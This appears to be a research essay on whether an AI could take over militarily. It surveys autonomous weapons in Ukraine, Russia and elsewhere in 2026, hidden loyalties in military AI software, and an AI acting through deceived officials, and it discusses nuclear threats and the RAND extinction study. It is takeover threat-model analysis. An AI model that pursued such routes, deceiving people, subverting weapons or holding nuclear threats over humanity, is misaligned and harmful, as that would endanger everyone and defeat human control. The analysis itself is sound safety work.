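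Armed forces keep important weapons off public networks and can disconnect the rest, which is a strong reason to doubt this route. But OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too, and such separation may have gaps that nobody has found. Armies are also connecting more weapons to shared software. One project in the GAO review, for instance, is a system to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously. Whoever controlled such a system might control many weapons at once.

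Disabling a weapon is much easier than commanding it. An intruder can ground a fleet of drones by corrupting its software, but fighting with the fleet would require working communications, charged batteries and people who kept launching the drones. The owners would quickly notice once the drones attacked their own side. Hacking therefore seems better suited to briefly disabling armed forces than to giving an AI lasting control of them.

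### Weapons built for an AI

An AI might instead have weapons made for it. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with a researcher at the Forethought institute, lists "self-built hard power" as one of three ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. The group would build its own AI-controlled armed forces instead of subverting the existing ones. An AI acting for itself would need much the same things, including money, materials, factories and either workers or robots to staff them. Like Karnofsky's AIs in their headquarters, it would also need time, and it would need governments not to interfere before the weapons were ready.

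There is no known case of an AI acquiring an arsenal. The nearest human precedent may be the Wagner Group, a private Russian army that grew large with money and weapons from the state. In June 2023 its fighters seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. So a government can let a known private force grow until it becomes dangerous. But the revolt lasted only about a day, and Wagner depended on the state for much of its ammunition. An AI's private army would have to be bigger than Wagner or much better, and supply itself.

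A secret AI arms factory is implausible because the government would notice the deliveries, the power use or the test flights, and it already has an army that could stop the AI. But the factory would not need to be secret if the government were the customer. Governments are paying for autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command to develop them. An AI that helped write the control software for those weapons might be able to hide its own code in it.

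Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, say an AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its owner but actually serves someone else. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, warns that the head of an AI company could use advanced AI to instil loyalties that others could not detect. In an AI takeover, the hidden loyalty would be to the AI's own goals. The state would pay for the arsenal and guard it, believing that it was in charge, so the AI would need far less industry of its own than if it had to build the weapons itself. However, nobody has shown that such a loyalty could survive military testing, and an army that bought from several suppliers would be harder to subvert.

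### Acting through people

An AI would need the least new technology if it acted through people, because armies, weapons and chains of command already exist. It would only need to influence the people who give orders, or pass its own orders off as theirs. It might advise a president who came to rely on it, as in Turchin's scenario, or pay people who thought they were working for an ordinary company. People already do many things based on what they read on a computer. For example, a police officer who looks up a driver and finds an arrest warrant will normally make the arrest without asking who entered the warrant.

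Enough people would have to obey for long enough. Most people would presumably refuse to help a machine overthrow their government, but they might not know they were doing so, since each might see only a routine order or a well-paid job. The harder problem for the AI is that a plot involving thousands of people is likely to leak. Orders to attack one's own capital are also not routine, so soldiers would question them, phone someone or stay in barracks.

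Davidson and colleagues see this ability to refuse as one of the main checks on any seizure of power. Taking over a country requires force, and until now force has required many people, each of whom can disobey, desert or warn others. Even a dictator therefore needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

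Refusal does not always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the authorities replaced him and the army went in without him. In Moscow, by contrast, the plotters could not find enough people willing to shoot.

If machines do the work of soldiers, whoever controls the machines no longer needs anyone's consent. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about human plotters, such as a head of state or the head of an AI company. They think the risk is especially high if armed forces deploy fully autonomous AI or if one AI project gets far ahead of its rivals. The argument also applies to an AI that wants power for itself. Such an AI has to deceive or persuade a great many people as long as people do the fighting, but once drones and robots do most of it, the AI may need to deceive only the few people who supervise the machines.

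Machines could in principle refuse orders too, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript. Forethought recommends that developers make their AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and that they write these rules into contracts with governments. This would be a useful safeguard against human plotters, but it is weaker than it looks because copies of one model will probably all decide the same way, whereas soldiers decide individually. A single flaw or hidden loyalty could therefore remove the whole check at once. An AI that is itself seizing power would also have no reason to refuse its own orders.

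Governments may not want to buy machines that refuse orders. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals in favour of the Pentagon's decision to exclude it, and that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. His worry is fair, because a model that can refuse an unlawful order may also refuse a lawful one by mistake, and soldiers could die as a result. But if a military makes its machines unable to refuse any order and then replaces its soldiers with them, nobody will be left who might disobey a dictator or an AI.

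## How autonomous are weapons at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026, software can do almost every part of an attack without a person, but very few weapons do all of it. Usually a pilot finds a target and marks it on a screen, then software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. Ukrainian officials say Russia has also begun to use drones that pick their own targets. All these weapons still need people to build, load and launch them. No army has reached the point Davidson and colleagues worry about, where machines do the fighting and hardly anyone is left who could refuse an order.

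### Which parts of an attack can software do?

Navigation is the easiest part to automate. Cruise missiles have flown themselves to fixed points for decades. In Ukraine, where both armies jam satellite navigation, some drones find their way by comparing their camera view with stored satellite maps, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Business Insider (summarised by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg). Ground robots are further behind. Ukraine's Achilles brigade has only just tried AI navigation on one in combat, which Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) calls a world first. Self-navigation is riskier over long distances. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres alone, an error could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

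Object recognition is also common. The software compares the camera image with examples it has learned and labels what it finds as a tank, a truck or another drone. Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. These labels give little information about a target, so software that reliably finds trucks may be unable to tell whether a truck carries shells or refugees.

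People usually still choose the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems could do individual tasks without direct human control, but typically did not find, select and attack targets on their own. The clearest exceptions, the Harpy and the Phalanx, are decades old. The Harpy attacks working radars and the Phalanx shoots at incoming missiles, which are both much easier for a weapon to pick out from their surroundings than enemy soldiers in a village.

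Who decides to fire is less obvious, because the decision may come well before the explosion. With terminal guidance, a person commits the drone to a target a few seconds before it hits. With a Phalanx in automatic mode, the crew makes the decision when they switch that mode on. If a drone has no radio link, the last human decision comes at launch. Nearly every attack therefore follows from some person's decision, but how much that person knew at the time varies.

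Coordination is the least developed function, and in combat it has not gone beyond small groups of drones.

| Weapon | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Radar-seeking loitering munition, such as the Harpy | Finds, chooses and hits a radar | Choose the area and launch |
| Attack drone with terminal guidance | Tracks the target and steers the last stretch | Fly the drone, choose the target, commit to the attack |
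| AI-guided interceptor drone | Does much of the chase | Launch it and approve the attack |
| Sea drone, such as Ukraine's Magura V7 | Assists | Pilot it |
| Ship's gun, such as the Phalanx | Finds, chooses and fires, in automatic mode | Set the criteria, stop it if necessary |
| Russian drone with no radio link | Navigates, recognises and chooses | Choose the area and the kind of target before launch |

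### Weapons in everyday use

Most of the growth in autonomy in 2026 has been in terminal guidance, software that keeps a weapon on its target during the final approach. Russia and Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many drones lose contact with their pilots before they reach their targets, and terminal guidance solves much of that problem cheaply. Both armies now use it routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small FPV (first-person-view) drone whose pilot steers by its camera until software takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026).

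The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company behind the guidance module, says the module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, its chief executive said two to four times for 10% more. These figures come from the seller, but a much smaller improvement would still be worth the added cost.

Ukraine's defence ministry ran a more useful test in September. Drones from seven companies each had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it succeeded in two of three attempts, and six did. This is good evidence that the software can follow a vehicle. But as the ministry describes it, the test had a single target, so it would not have shown whether a drone could tell a Russian vehicle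 from a Ukrainian one.

The ministry also says that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of the year. Without the starting number, we can't tell whether they are a large or very small share of Ukraine's drone strikes. Ukraine recorded about 257,000 drone strikes of all kinds in October, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026).

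Interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones, are catching up in autonomy. Ukraine uses them against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds in several versions under the name Geran. In late 2025 the deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that fully automated interceptors did not exist yet, though some devices had part of the technology, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. By June 2026 the defence minister had announced an interceptor that automated 95% of an attack on a Shahed, from launch to destruction, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The percentage is hard to interpret, since the remaining 5% presumably includes the operator's click, which the attack still requires.

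AI-assisted interceptions are still rare. SkyFall, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, counted dozens of AI-assisted hits on Shahed-type drones among thousands of interceptions, according to Varenikova in *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*. SkyFall is also quietly testing software that recognises people.

Sea drones have had major successes with little autonomy. The Magura V7 is a seven-metre speedboat that can wait at sea for days and carries anti-aircraft missiles. In May 2025 it shot down two Russian fighter jets, but human pilots controlled it, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*.

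Automated air defence has the longest record. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile that Houthi forces had fired at it in the Red Sea. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where incoming rockets will land and which are worth shooting down. These systems protect a ship or a town from incoming fire, so they would help an AI protect its own hardware, the second of the four tasks, but not reach people elsewhere.

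### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). The defence ministry confirmed in April that it was aiming for more than 7 million in 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*).

Some reports give figures higher than seven million. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) relies on an interview with one serviceman, a former member of parliament. The 10 million in TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* is President Zelensky's figure for the factories' annual capacity, not their actual output. Despite its headline, the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) is about procurement. The ministry's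 purchasing agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Independent analysts expected only 5 to 6 million drones in 2026, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*. Seven million is therefore a target, and nobody has published a count for the year.

According to the Polish research centre OSW (2025), Ukraine set aside 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, for domestically made drones in 2025 and later added about $5 billion. OSW expected output of more than 4.5 million drones. Dividing the original $18.5 billion by 4.5 million gives roughly $4,100 a drone, but that average is a poor guide to the price of either small FPV drones or long-range aircraft, which cost far more.

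Ukraine's programme has also been used the most in combat. Its forces recorded more than 2 million drone strikes on Russian targets between the start of the year and 17 November, and said that these killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 soldiers. Many of the targets were vehicles, antennas and warehouses. The monthly number of strikes rose from about 106,000 in January to 257,000 in October. The specialists who check each hit work for the Ukrainian government, which is a party to the war.

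Russia's output is harder to establish because most estimates come from Ukraine, which is at war with it. Ukraine's top commander, Oleksandr Syrsky, said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). The Ukrainian General Staff had put the increase over 2025 at 3 million, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026), which implies that Russia made a little over 4 million in 2025. Yet TechRadar gives a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, and in April 2025 Vladimir Putin claimed 1.5 million. The low figures may be older, and the high one is a Ukrainian account of what Russia plans to make.

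Russia seems to have gone further than Ukraine in letting drones choose their own targets. Its V2U and MS001 drones carry computers that select targets, Ukrainian officials say in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that the American analyst Rob Lee told the BBC that Russia also uses AI on its Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and on Geran drones against Kyiv. Lee added that automatic target recognition still produces a significant number of errors.

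The latest example is an attack on Kyiv on 2 December. The air force counted 29 jet-powered drones heading for the city in five hours, and the mayor reported eight deaths (UNN, *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv*, 2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said that jamming over the city had blocked satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones were hitting Kyiv virtually "at random" under their own guidance (UNN, *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system*, 2026). He also said that some drones search for a target until they run out of fuel, while others may strike without identifying one precisely (Adevărul, *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*, 2026).

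"Autonomous guidance" here could mean that a drone uses stored maps to fly to an address a person gave it, or that it searches a city and chooses what to hit. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can do the latter, and that analysts see the recent daytime attacks as a way to train and calibrate the software. A statement made on 2 December does not make clear which kind of drone killed people that day.

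### The United States, China, Israel and Turkey

The United States builds far fewer drones and pays far more for its leading one. Its most advanced programme is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two competing designs into production, from General Atomics and Anduril. It wants more than 150 jets by the end of the decade, at about $30 million each. It had received the first two by late September and calls them semi-autonomous. In an October test, a fighter pilot gave one of the jets general tactical instructions in flight, and its software worked out how to follow them. None of the jets has been used in combat.

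American production of cheap drones is small. Bloomberg put it at about 100,000 combat drones a year. The Pentagon ordered another 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company under its Drone Dominance programme, about as many drones as Ukraine produced every three hours, on average, in 2025.

In January 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones that could supposedly plan their own flight paths when jammed. No independent observer has verified this. TechRadar estimates that China makes about 2 million drones a year, mostly simple civilian ones. Its armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979. China affects current wars more through its factories than its soldiers, because both Russia and Ukraine have relied on Chinese parts.

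Israel has exported the Harpy since the 1990s. In 2020, Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces with the Harop, a descendant of the Harpy that has a camera and an operator. Israel's defence ministry reported arms exports of $14.8 billion in 2024, nearly half of them missiles, rockets and air defence systems. In Gaza, AI has reportedly been used to choose targets. The magazine +972 and the Guardian described two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, which propose and rank targets for a person to approve but do not fire weapons themselves. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify terrorists and says that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence.

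Turkey's best-known drone is the Bayraktar TB2, which a crew flies from the ground. Militaries have used it in combat in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and its maker, Baykar, reported $1.8 billion in exports for 2024. Baykar is also developing an uncrewed fighter, the Kızılelma, and announced in November 2025 that the aircraft had shot down a jet-powered target drone in a test. The most controversial Turkish weapon is the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter.

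### Output and prices

*Autonomous Systems Wage War* puts the cost of a small attack drone at about $500. The Fourth Law's figures imply a cost of $750 to $1,500 without the autonomy module, if a $150 module adds 10% to 20%. Interceptors cost more because they have to catch a fast aircraft, but Just Security notes that they are cheap compared with the missiles that do the same job.

| Item | Figure | Source and date |
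|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all military drones, 2025 | At least 4 million | Euromaidan Press, January 2026 |
| Ukraine, target for 2026 | More than 7 million | Wall, April 2026 |
| Ukraine, interceptor drones | More than 1,500 a day | UNN's *Ukraine produces over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily*, for December 2025 and January 2026 |
| Russia, FPV drones, plan for 2026 | 7.3 million, a Ukrainian claim | Kyiv Post, May 2026 |
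| United States, combat drones | About 100,000 a year | Bloomberg, in Euromaidan Press, January 2026 |
| China, all drones | About 2 million a year, mostly civilian | TechRadar, 2026 |
| Small attack drone | About $500 | *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, 2025 |
| Terminal guidance module | From $150 | Hindustan Times, October 2026 |
| Sting interceptor drone | About $2,500 | Just Security, 2026 |
| Patriot interceptor missile | More than $3 million | Just Security, 2026 |
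| American uncrewed combat jet | About $30 million, a target | Hindustan Times, October 2026 |

### Has a machine already chosen to kill someone?

The first famous claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting there in 2020, when forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating convoys, and that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that any Kargu-2 had attacked without such a link, or that one had killed anybody, but newspapers around the world reported that a robot had attacked people on its own for the first time. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

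New Scientist published a second claim on 10 June 2026 (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Oleksandr Kokhanovsky, a Ukrainian drone maker, told the magazine that a unit had tried out ten "Terminator" drones near Bakhmut two years earlier, and that they flew three to five kilometres towards the front and then attacked whatever their software found. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) treats this as the first autonomous killing of human beings.

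The evidence is weaker than that suggests. The drones sent back no video, so the unit flew piloted drones over the area afterwards, found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and inferred that the Terminators had hit them. The Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV, in its account of the interview, says that Kokhanovsky was not present and that the defence ministry did not answer the magazine's questions. Artillery and ordinary drones also killed people near Bakhmut, so the Terminators may not have killed these soldiers. Kokhanovsky supplied the technology and has an interest in its reputation, although his story is not an obvious boast. HuffPost Greece adds that Ukraine's government reportedly bans AI from the final stage of an attack. Terminal guidance is widely used, so the ban presumably covers choosing the target, not steering the drone towards it.

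The best-documented case is from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew with about five others towards a petrol station, missed it and exploded against a nearby apartment building, killing three civilians. It had most likely been heading for the station's propane tanks. The New York Times published an investigation in August. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage found no antennas for contact with an operator. In two of the drones they found a consumer Nvidia minicomputer with images of the terrain and code that listed the kinds of object to attack.

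That is much stronger evidence than in the other two cases, but it supports a narrower claim than "fully autonomous", the phrase in Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Operators had directed the drone towards a particular petrol station (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*), and the software then selected a target there. The weapon was still autonomous by the usual definition, since nobody approved the specific target. But the software had not selected these three people as targets, and they died because the drone failed to get around a building.

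Outsiders can seldom check such claims, because a drone that attacks a target chosen by a person can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses its own, and differ only in software. The explosion usually destroys the computer. An army holds whatever survives, and it may want to hide its own weapon or make the enemy's look worse. The investigators at Zaporizhzhia were lucky that the Russians had not encrypted the module, which they could easily do in future. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups quote an Amnesty official who speaks of growing reports that armies are deploying such weapons. Autonomous attacks on people have probably happened, perhaps many times, but nobody can say how many.

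### How far has swarming gone?

The drone swarms used in combat are small. Drones in a swarm have to coordinate, recognise what they see, avoid collisions and lock on to their targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian forces have flown more than a hundred swarm missions using software from the company Swarmer that lets a group of drones decide which of them strikes first. It also reported that the technology has proved far harder to build than developers expected. One pilot directs each group, and people choose its target before the attack starts. The drones then "do the rest", as a Ukrainian officer put it in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Israel reportedly used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021. Nobody has shown a swarm of hundreds in battle. In 2026 Britain and Ukraine signed a deal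 to share battlefield data to develop AI swarms, which suggests that the work is far from finished.

Armies want autonomous drones largely because jamming cuts the radio link, but the members of a swarm normally need radio to coordinate. The half-dozen drones at Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing, so they could not be jammed, but they also could not easily have shared which targets were already taken. Since 2025, Russia has used networks in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. These networks could one day support a swarm, but relaying a pilot's commands does not in itself coordinate the drones.

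### What these weapons still need from people

A drone with no radio link can attack without human help, but it takes many people to prepare it. When SkyFall demonstrated its AI interceptor in a forest, five men launched the practice target and a pilot stood by with a remote control. Somebody has to charge the batteries, attach the warhead and carry the drone to within range. According to Syrsky, Russia planned to make 7.8 million warheads in 2026 along with its FPV drones, and at present soldiers attach the warheads to the drones.

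Reusable weapons need repairs, and Ukraine's defence ministry has approved a mobile workshop for drones, according to UA.News' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026). Attack drones destroy themselves, so they need little maintenance but constant replacement, and the factories that make them depend on imported parts. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian intelligence counted 93 foreign-made electronic components in one version of the Geran-5.

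Drones that navigate by camera need recent pictures of the ground. People have to obtain and load these pictures, which can go out of date after a change of season or a bombardment. Other drones rely on communication networks owned by someone else. The Hornet, a strike drone that Ukrainian forces use, connects to its operator through Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off the terminals that Russian troops were using without authorisation, and Russia had to fall back on other links.

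People also supply the list of things to attack and the examples that teach the software to recognise them. SkyFall trained its system on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions from years of war, and dozens of other companies use the same footage. An army that wanted drones to recognise something new, such as civilians hiding in a forest, would first have to collect new examples.

Drones that choose their own targets are the hardest to commandeer in flight, because they have no antenna and so can't receive orders, even from their owners. An AI that wanted to misuse them would have to alter the maps, software or target list before launch, and would still depend on soldiers to launch them in a direction that suited it. The American jets are more vulnerable because they accept instructions in the air. One has switched from one company's autonomy software to another's in mid-flight,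 so whoever controlled the updates could change how a whole fleet behaves. For now that fleet is very small, and it needs ground crews.

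## Could missiles and nuclear weapons kill everyone?

The missiles and nuclear weapons that exist today almost certainly could not kill everyone. Conventional missiles could help an AI defeat an army, but there are far too few of them to kill eight billion people. A nuclear war might kill billions, mostly through hunger, but would probably leave many survivors. It would also destroy much of the electricity and chip supply that an AI needs.

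### Conventional missiles

A conventional missile typically carries a few hundred kilograms of explosive to a known location, which may be more than a thousand kilometres away. Missiles are well suited to the first of the four tasks, defeating armed forces, because an air force depends on a limited number of runways, fuel depots, radars and command posts, most of which can't move.

Governments keep their missile stocks secret, so there is no reliable world total, but public estimates for single countries are in the thousands. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military estimated that China's rocket force had about 3,500 missiles, some of them nuclear. Ukrainian officials have estimated that Russia makes a few thousand long-range missiles a year.

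Those numbers are tiny next to the world's population. In 1944 and 1945 Germany fired about 3,000 V-2 rockets, mostly at London and Antwerp, and by common estimates they killed about 9,000 people, or three per rocket. Modern missiles are far more accurate, but even if each one killed 100 people, the Chinese stock would kill 350,000. Killing eight billion would take 80 million missiles. At $1 million each, a low price for a long-range missile, they would cost $80 trillion, more than half of the world's annual economic output.

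Even 100 deaths per missile is too high an estimate for the third task, reaching dispersed people. The average would fall as survivors left the cities, until each missile was hitting a single farmhouse, which would first have to be located. Missiles could kill many more people indirectly, by wrecking waterworks, ports and power stations, but an AI would need some of the same infrastructure. Clymer's story uses missiles more plausibly, to weaken two armies, while disease causes the mass deaths.

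### Nuclear arsenals and the RAND study

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and about 4,012 of those were deployed. SIPRI (2026) attributes 5,420 warheads to Russia and 5,042 to the United States, together 86% of the total.

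Killing everyone directly would require the 12,187 warheads to kill an average of about 656,000 people each. The Hiroshima bomb killed roughly 140,000 by the end of 1945. Most modern warheads are much more powerful, and one might kill 656,000 people in the middle of a very large city. But few places are that crowded, and billions of people live in villages and small towns.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied the question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, described the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using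 nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because they thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

For nuclear war, they assumed that an AI could somehow launch every warhead in the world, and they still expected survivors, for three reasons.

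- People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all.
- Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most material to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- There are not enough warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

The RAND report concluded that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" by nuclear war, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The team could not rule out extinction caused by pathogens.

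RAND also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods. It would need to have extinction as an objective and to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons. It would also have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep operating without human maintainers after society collapsed, so that it could go after the survivors.

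The hypothesis was easy to defend as worded, since a scenario could be worrying without being a conclusive threat. The nuclear finding depends less on the wording because it rests on the number of warheads and the distribution of people. It could change if the arsenals did. The world had more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and in *AI 2027* an arms race produces new nuclear missiles. Nuclear weapons could also kill the survivors of another catastrophe. According to The Sociable, RAND wrote that a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes hit the surviving population centres. A published reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objects that an AI which had already taken control would be in no hurry to kill people.

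### Nuclear winter

Most deaths in a large nuclear war might come after the explosions. In a nuclear winter, burning cities send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight. The ground cools, harvests fail and people starve, even in countries that no warhead hit. In some climate models, both hemispheres start cooling within weeks and are coldest two to three years after the war.

Scientists are divided over how badly a nuclear war would affect the climate, according to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). The American National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress ordered in 2021, considered scenarios ranging from a single detonation to large exchanges. It traced the effects from the fires and the spread of smoke to the damage to ecosystems and economies, and found major uncertainties and data gaps at every stage.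 For example, a strike on missile silos in open country would burn much less than a strike on cities. The committee recommended that agencies compare the competing models systematically. Its members also wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes and focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

The National Academies did not assess radioactive fallout or estimate how many people would die. Other researchers' estimates range from one to five billion deaths, according to energyskeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a blog post about the report. Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive. They would be hungry, poor and more vulnerable to the next disaster, and the RAND researchers thought this could itself create a high risk of extinction. But an AI that wanted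 everyone dead could not rely on a nuclear winter, because estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of five.

### What a nuclear war would do to the AI

An AI that started a nuclear war would probably destroy the infrastructure it runs on. In RAND's pandemic scenario, that infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. A nuclear war would probably cause this sooner, because it would destroy equipment as well as kill the people who operate it. Many power stations, ports and data centres are near cities. A warhead exploding at high altitude can also damage electrical equipment over a wide area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, more than 1,000 kilometres away.

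Chips would be even harder to replace than power. A handful of factories, mainly in Taiwan, make the most advanced ones, using machines and materials from several other countries. An AI might keep running for years on undamaged chips in a sheltered data centre with its own power supply, but it could not replace them as they failed unless it had already built an industry that ran without people.

This problem would not deter an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, or one that had already moved its industry underground, as Turchin's AI tries to do. A smaller war might help an AI by destroying the armies that could stop it, which is why Clymer's AI hopes for one.

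Nuclear weapons could be more useful to an AI as a threat than in an attack. If an AI controlled even a few warheads and people believed it would use them, they might not dare to bomb its data centres. The AI would then have protected its hardware, the second task, without detonating any of them. Such a threat would be much more useful to an AI trying to gain control than to one trying to cause human extinction.

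### Could an AI launch the weapons itself?

An AI could cause a nuclear attack by launching the weapons itself or by leading people to launch them. RAND considered two ways an AI might launch them itself. A government could deliberately make AI part of its launch decisions, or an AI could gain unauthorised control, most likely through computer systems, at a future time when safeguards were weak.

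Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures and equipment used to order and carry out a launch. It is unusually conservative because it must work whenever a legitimate order arrives but never without one, and nobody can undo a mistaken launch. Officials are therefore reluctant to change equipment they trust. They keep important parts off public networks and usually require more than one person to carry out an order. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that transmits nuclear orders.

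The armed forces also have a good reason to want people involved. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

Conservatism about nuclear weapons has not prevented all automation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the last step to launch. Leaders who fear losing their command in a first strike may see some automation as the safer choice.

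On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that five other nuclear-armed states (Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have also said in some form that humans will remain in control. The two nuclear-armed states not among these seven are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

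These are statements of intent, without inspections to verify them. Still, the governments give up little by making them, because no leader has an obvious interest in letting a machine decide on a nuclear war. An AI would therefore find it very hard to launch the weapons itself unless it had already gained control of a nuclear-armed state by other means. But the Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warnings, assessments and lists of options that a president would see first.

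### Could an AI lead people to launch them?

Well before today's language models, the World Economic Forum (2018) described a RAND paper on the risk that computers would upset the basic rules of nuclear deterrence and lead humans into "devastating decisions". The 2025 RAND report distinguishes two kinds of disinformation that might cause such decisions. One targets political beliefs, for example by persuading leaders that an enemy is about to attack. The other falsifies technical data, such as the signals that would show missiles in flight.

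An AI would not need to control any weapons to provoke a nuclear launch with a false warning, but it would have to fool many people and instruments at once. Petrov doubted the satellites because the attack they showed made no military sense. Officers can also compare satellite data with radar, and leaders can telephone each other. RAND researchers examined six ways in which AI could cause a major war and concluded that none was likely to trigger one directly. Leaders have tended to manage crises rather than escalate them, and nuclear deterrence and human oversight also restrain leaders.

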